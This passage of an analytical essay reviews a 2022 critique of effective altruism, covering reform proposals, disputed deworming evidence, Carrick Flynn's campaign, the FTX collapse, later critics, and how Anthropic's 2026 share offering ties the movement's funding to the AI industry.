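The evidence for his claim is mostly testimony. When the paper came out, Cremer said that some senior researchers had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders, though she didn't know whether that fear was justified. MacAskill said he was sorry about what she and Kemp had gone through and offered to help fund more criticism. Cremer's account is worrying because debate suffers when researchers keep quiet to protect a grant, even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism. But to show that funders chose worse ideas over better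 ones, we would also need to know which applications they rejected. The criticism did survive, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) later published *Democratising Risk* as a book chapter.

Cremer answered the funders' interest in criticism with a list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*. The movement adopted few of them. After FTX collapsed, Julia Wise, who had spoken to Ackermann for the article, led a small project to sort through ideas for reform. Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) say in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* that the work took about two person-months and found few "clear wins". Its results, collected in *2023 project on reforms in EA*, are mostly non-binding advice for organisations.

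| Cremer's proposal | Outcome of the 2023 project |
|---|---|
| Detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grant-making | Advice for grant-makers on conflict-of-interest policies |
| Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers | A guide to whistleblowing and other ways to raise concerns |
| Each institution to halve its reliance on EA funding within five years | Judged a wider range of funders beneficial but hard to achieve |
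| Collective funding decisions within five years | No such system |

Outside the project, users of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have voted on how to divide a small donation fund. This resembles the experiments Cremer suggested as a first step, but the sums are tiny compared with those the large funders control. Wise, Gooen and Donald also published a longer list of possible reforms, most of which no one had yet taken up.

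Collective decisions would have problems too. An electorate of effective altruists would still be two-thirds male and mostly from rich countries. The general public would probably vote to fund causes that are already popular, whereas EA tries to find overlooked ones.

Cremer and Kemp have a better case on public policy. They want citizens' assemblies to consider proposals for reducing existential risk, since ordinary people would live with the consequences. A law that allowed worldwide surveillance would bind everyone, whereas people can refuse to use a donated malaria net.

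### Can effective altruists trust their measurements?

Timnit Gebru compares effective altruists' calculations to machine-learning models, which may do badly on cases missing from their training data. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect for light-skinned men, but the worst one got about a third of darker-skinned women wrong. Similarly, a charity evaluator with good data on deaths and incomes will favour charities that affect those, and may overlook one that spends ten years getting a law changed.

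MacAskill has made a related criticism. He told The Politic that effective altruists often treat doing good as a purely technical question and overlook the ethical assumptions in their analysis. For example, they usually count welfare but give no weight to strong environmental concerns.

Even the categories involve choices. Global health campaigners began using the label "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s to attract money for illnesses that HIV, tuberculosis and malaria had overshadowed. Taillandier and colleagues describe how Max Dalton, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared research programmes in 2015 and counted HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as neglected too, reasoning that they were also short of money. Dalton had no previous experience with tropical diseases, and his definition removed a distinction that the specialists had drawn on purpose.

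Ackermann's example is deworming. The 2004 study behind it, by Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, covered 75 schools in western Kenya that began receiving the drugs at different times. Treatment reduced absence from school by about a quarter. Ten years later, a follow-up compared pupils from the schools treated first with those from the schools treated last, who had received about 2.4 fewer years of deworming. Among those with paid jobs, the first group earned about 20% more.

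Other researchers reanalysed the original data in 2015, found errors and judged the evidence on school attendance much weaker. Reviews by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, found little or no average benefit from mass deworming. Ackermann is right that the evidence is disputed, but she wrongly says the disputed finding was that deworming would save huge numbers of lives. GiveWell's case for deworming rested mainly on higher earnings in adulthood.

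GiveWell knew about the dispute but kept funding deworming because the drugs are so cheap. Suppose a dollar's worth of pills adds $100 to a child's lifetime earnings if the study is right, and nothing if it is wrong. Even if the study has only a one in ten chance of being right, that dollar adds $10 to the child's expected earnings. GiveWell reasoned similarly. It cut the measured effect on earnings by almost 90%, and deworming still looked better than giving cash.

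In August 2022, two months before Ackermann's article, GiveWell began requiring its top charities to have a high likelihood of substantial impact. Deworming charities, including the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which Taillandier and colleagues discuss, lost their places on the list. They have not returned, though they can still receive other grants from GiveWell. Ackermann doesn't mention the change.

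Deworming shows that a charity evaluator's estimates can rest on weak evidence, but the critics could discover this only because someone had collected data they could check. A few years earlier, researchers had also found serious errors in a widely used estimate of how much good deworming does per dollar. Giving What We Can, which had relied on the estimate, revised its figures in 2012, though MacAskill admitted to 80,000 Hours that the group had been "incredibly sluggish" to respond.

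Such mistakes are much harder to catch in longtermist work. One donor told Taillandier and colleagues that, with a longtermist view, expected values are "kind of like magic numbers". Ackermann complains both that EA relies too much on measurement and that nobody can measure what its AI grants achieve. These complaints are compatible if she wants donors to accept more kinds of evidence, as Vanessa Daniel does when she says the data already support grassroots organising, but not if she just wants less measurement.

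### Can effective altruists win political support?

Carrick Flynn ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district. He had grown up in the state and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, but had voted in only two of the past 30 elections. Bankman-Fried's committee, Protect Our Future, backed him with $11 million. Flynn's platform prioritised economic growth and preparing for pandemics, while Andrea Salinas promised better protection for workers and stronger gun laws. The expensive television advertisements made people suspicious, and one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Flynn came second to Salinas, with about half as many votes.

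Daniel Eth, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, posted a long post-mortem of the campaign on the EA Forum. He was surprised that Flynn hadn't won over the general public, because Flynn seemed "unusually selfless and intelligent, even for an EA". He advised future candidates to vote more regularly and spend more time in the area, and warned that politics could weaken the movement's habits of careful reasoning. Ackermann thinks this missed the point, and Eth's surprise suggests she is right. Some commenters on his post concluded instead that the movement should lobby politicians rather than try to elect them.

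One defeat is weak evidence about a whole movement, but it wasn't the only failure. Open Philanthropy's political arm and Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by Bankman-Fried's brother, spent more than $18 million on a California initiative to fund pandemic research through a new tax, but the initiative never reached that November's ballot.

Ackermann concluded that EA's academic and technological roots "likely can't support its hopes for expanding its influence". Flynn lost his election, but California and New York have since passed laws addressing catastrophic AI risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents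 within 72 hours.

Elected legislators passed these laws, and many people who want rules for AI companies have no interest in effective altruism, so the laws are not victories for the movement as such. But they show that politicians will act on dangers that Ackermann compared to science fiction.

Far more money has also entered AI politics, much of it from the industry. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Ackermann expected billionaires to keep promoting EA's causes and candidates, but some of the richest donors in AI politics were paying to defeat supporters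 of AI regulation.

EA's political influence has often come through officials instead of elections. Cremer and Kemp pointed out in 2021 that a report by the UN Secretary-General had discussed existential risks, that Boris Johnson had cited Toby Ord as prime minister, and that a think tank was passing researchers' advice to the British government. In 2024 Open Philanthropy joined the UK's science department in a £5 million grants programme for research on how to do research better, as Taillandier and colleagues report. Ackermann may therefore have misjudged EA's influence, even if she was right about voters. Influence through officials should worry her more than Flynn's campaign, because Oregon voters could reject him.

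## How was the article received, and did later events bear it out?

Ackermann's article drew little public response. The one detailed reply came from an anonymous EA Forum user, who posted an annotated copy and counted 13 false claims and 24 misleading ones. The user thought Ackermann had written in good faith, and invited corrections. The post has 12 comments, whereas Daniel Eth's post about the Flynn campaign already had 93 when Ackermann wrote about it. Neither MacAskill nor any other EA leader seems to have answered her in public, and she doesn't seem to have answered the annotator.

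Some commenters added to the annotator's case, for instance by pointing out that every donor has to choose between causes. Others corrected the annotator. One objected to a note that treated MacAskill as one prominent effective altruist among many. MacAskill helped found the movement and wrote the main books introducing both EA and longtermism, so readers could fairly assume that many effective altruists share his views. That is a good defence of Ackermann, who relies heavily on his latest book. Another wanted to cite the political views in the 2020 EA survey, but Rethink Priorities had dropped its question about politics that year to make room for other questions.

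A total of 37 errors sounds damning, but it counts a wrong job title the same as a wrong account of what longtermists believe.

### Three factual slips

Ackermann calls MacAskill "a Cambridge philosopher", but he worked at Oxford, having earlier studied at Cambridge. *Inside the Effective Altruism Movement to Do More Good* (Bajekal, 2022) had introduced him as an Oxford philosopher two months earlier. Ackermann also wrongly credits the 2020 survey to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an easier mistake to make because the centre supported Rethink Priorities' work on it.

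Her third mistake matters more. She writes that, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, $46 billion "was committed to EA causes between 2015 and 2021". But the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) is of how much money people intended to give at some point in the future, as things stood in July 2021:

| Source of the money | Estimated commitment |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $22.5 billion |
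| Bankman-Fried and his FTX colleagues | $16.5 billion |
| GiveWell's other donors, counting their future gifts | $3.3 billion |
| Everyone else | $3.8 billion |
| Total | $46.1 billion |

Most of the $46.1 billion was the paper value of shares that the donors still owned. The movement was giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total. The same author estimated the 2015 total at about $10 billion, and most of the growth since then had come from the rising price of Facebook shares and the creation of FTX. He also warned that the $46.1 billion could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

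Ackermann missed much better evidence in the same article for her worry about a few billionaire donors than the $46 billion figure. Two fortunes made up 85% of the total, and the author cautioned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%" if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it. He advised effective altruists to avoid investing their own savings in similar assets because the movement already depended heavily on them.

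The dependence then grew. In 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (May 2022), MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion but noted that cryptocurrency is hard to value. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* puts the movement's potential wealth at its mid-2022 peak at close to $50 billion, nearly half of it Bankman-Fried's.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 25 days after Ackermann's article came out. Customers had deposited money with the exchange to trade cryptocurrencies. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research, which had secretly borrowed billions of dollars of those deposits. Much of Alameda's wealth was in a digital token that FTX had created. When a news report on Alameda's finances appeared in early November, the token's price fell and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't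 pay them because it no longer had the deposits.

The Future Fund's team resigned the day before FTX, which financed the fund, filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), including MacAskill, questioned whether FTX's business was legitimate and expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. The fund had committed about $160 million since February.

Charities lost unpaid grants they had budgeted for. Grants that had already been paid were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes "claw back" gifts to repay the people it owes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Future Fund grants were clawed back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million.

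A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he received a 25-year prison sentence the following March. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, pleaded guilty to fraud, testified against him and received two years. Ackermann identified Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, as the founder of a political committee that mostly supported Republicans. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to make illegal political donations, among other things, and received seven and a half years.

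Ackermann had raised some of the right questions. She asked why wealthy people should decide where money goes when they may be taking it from their workers or the public, "as may be the case with some crypto executives". She worried that a few billionaires were deciding the movement's direction. She also wondered whether Bankman-Fried had stopped spending on politics because the cryptocurrency market was doing badly.

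Ackermann did not predict the fraud at FTX. She reported Sam Bankman-Fried's plan to give away up to $1 billion in 2022 without asking whether he had the money. She can hardly be faulted for this, since professional investors missed the fraud too, but it means that FTX's collapse did not simply prove her right.

Ackermann feared that donors like Bankman-Fried would have too much power over the movement. Charities faced a different problem in November, when his money vanished. Finding more donors would help with both problems, but not always equally. For example, a hundred cryptocurrency millionaires would share power more widely than one billionaire, yet a crash could still ruin them all at once.

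Bankman-Fried's fraud raised another objection, which Ackermann had not made, that earning to give could tempt people to excuse terrible conduct. If $5,000 saves a life, someone who steals $5 million and gives it to the right charity might claim to have saved a thousand people. MacAskill had warned against such reasoning in *What We Owe the Future*, where he wrote that calculations which justify doing harm for good consequences are almost never correct in practice. His warning did not stop Bankman-Fried, though few effective altruists would defend what Bankman-Fried did.

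In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk thinks it far too simple to reject the whole philosophy because one of its followers was a fraud, but says the case illustrates some of its faults. In his view, which a critic could also have argued before the collapse, the movement's leaders were so keen to find the cleverest way of relieving suffering that they neglected basic questions about how people behave and how well anyone can predict the results of their actions.

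### Other critics from 2022 to 2024

Others made these charges both before and after Ackermann. In September 2022, a month before her article, Nathan J. Robinson attacked effective altruism in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs. He objected to earning to give and to the movement's interest in AI, and argued that socialism was the most effective form of altruism.

In a 2023 essay, Alice Crary argued, like Ackermann, that longtermists draw attention away from present suffering and leave the institutions that cause it in place. In 2024 Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on what they call "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Ackermann focused on who funds effective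 altruism and what it funds, and did not trace the movement to eugenics.

These similarities are not evidence that Ackermann influenced the later critics. Crary makes her charges without citing Ackermann. Gebru and Torres were already critics of longtermism in 2022, when Ackermann interviewed Gebru and cited Torres on climate change, so they are more likely to have influenced her than the reverse.

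In Wired at the end of November 2022, Gebru also argued that people who claimed to fear powerful AI were paying to build it, citing Anthropic as an example. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021, and its early investors included Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Bankman-Fried's companies had invested $500 million in it six months before Ackermann's article. Ackermann lists Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried as donors to longtermist causes but mentions neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, an omission that looks much more significant in 2026 than it did at the time.

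### Anthropic's fortunes

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

All seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. The company and its employees have made large commitments of their own. The following values use the closing price on 23 November and come from figures in Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*:

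| Source of the money | Approximate value | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic owns | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledge | $118 billion | Undecided; they cannot sell some of their shares for up to a year |

Together these come to about $262 billion, roughly eleven times Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth in 2022. Like the $46 billion, this total measures what donors might give, and its largest part is the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The amounts in the first two rows alone fell by about $12 billion between 19 and 23 November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient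 Giving has directed just over $8 billion since 2014.

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Anthropic has many ties to the movement, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, have distanced themselves from it. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, works there and co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei and at least one other Anthropic co-founder have signed the pledge to give away a tenth of their income. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

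Some of Anthropic's first gifts have gone to conventional causes. The company has promised $50 million to a fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme, among others. Ackermann had used a local food bank as her example of a cause that effective altruists consider a distraction.

The comparison with FTX has limits. Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who works on detecting pandemics, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. But charities that had hired staff because they expected more donations could still be in trouble if the share price fell.

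Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. That may be difficult, because the movement's largest established funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, and its most likely new ones all have a lot of money in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit last year so that they would not profit from it personally.

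### Old and new complaints in 2026

Effective altruism was back in the news before the shares went on sale, partly because the Trump administration had attacked it for promoting "doom" about AI (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The US Department of War posted that it stood for "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Ackermann had called the movement conservative, but four years later a Republican administration was treating it as an enemy.

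The attack did not win the movement much support on the left. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued that the movement's excesses are far worse than the pessimism about AI that Trump dislikes. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the philosophy because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. This is close to Ackermann's complaint about who holds power, but it goes further. She had criticised the effects of the movement's ideas but had not claimed that rich people adopted them as an excuse.

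Jacob Davis updates Ackermann's complaint about priorities in the Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He reports that nearly $490 million of about $840 million in Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, and only about $150 million to global health and development. That is a longtermist share of 58%. Coefficient Giving's own figures put AI and biosecurity at about 40% of the $1 billion or more it says it directed that year, though some related grants may fall under other headings. Both sets of figures show a large longtermist programme, but only Davis's show it receiving most of the money.

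Davis adds that the money increasingly supports effective altruists themselves, through a growing number of fellowships, think tanks and conferences. His examples include Manifund, a fundraising organisation in the movement that recently hired Caroline Ellison despite loud objections. He also argues that AI safety no longer meets the movement's own tests for a good cause, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe and a field whose leading company is worth $1.5 trillion does not lack money.

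His point about money is weak, because investors bought Anthropic's shares mainly to profit from AI, and a company can be very rich while spending little on safety. He is more convincing about the old worry that safety research could backfire, because he lists several techniques that researchers developed partly to make AI systems safer and says they have mostly made the systems more capable.

Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, defends the movement by its results. He credits tens of thousands of donors with directing $1.4 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell and similar evaluators, and says this should save over 340,000 lives, which works out at about $4,100 a life. This is a strong answer to the claim that effective altruism does nothing for people alive today, but it doesn't address Ackermann's question about who should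 decide, or show whether the AI grants are any good.

The main new complaint is that the movement is too close to the companies it worries about. Williams (2026) makes this complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in AI Frontiers, and adds that effective altruists are too willing to hand the future over to AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". In 2022 Ackermann thought that effective altruists took the dangers of AI too seriously, whereas Williams takes those dangers seriously but doubts that a movement with so many ties to the industry will do enough to stop it.

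Such ties could affect people's judgement. If a charity that tests AI systems found a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models, and publishing the result cut the company's share price by 10%, the commitments in the table would fall by about $26 billion, including money that might have gone to that charity or to malaria nets. The testers would notice this even if nobody threatened them.

There is little direct evidence so far that money has changed anyone's conclusions. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A funder could also refuse a grant because it thought the group's work ineffective. But Karnofsky himself has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profits that might review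 the company's safety claims.

Some people in the movement have tried to address the problem. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it provided a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. New donors from Anthropic would reduce its dominance but increase the AI industry's influence. METR, the evaluator that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and says it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from those companies' employees.
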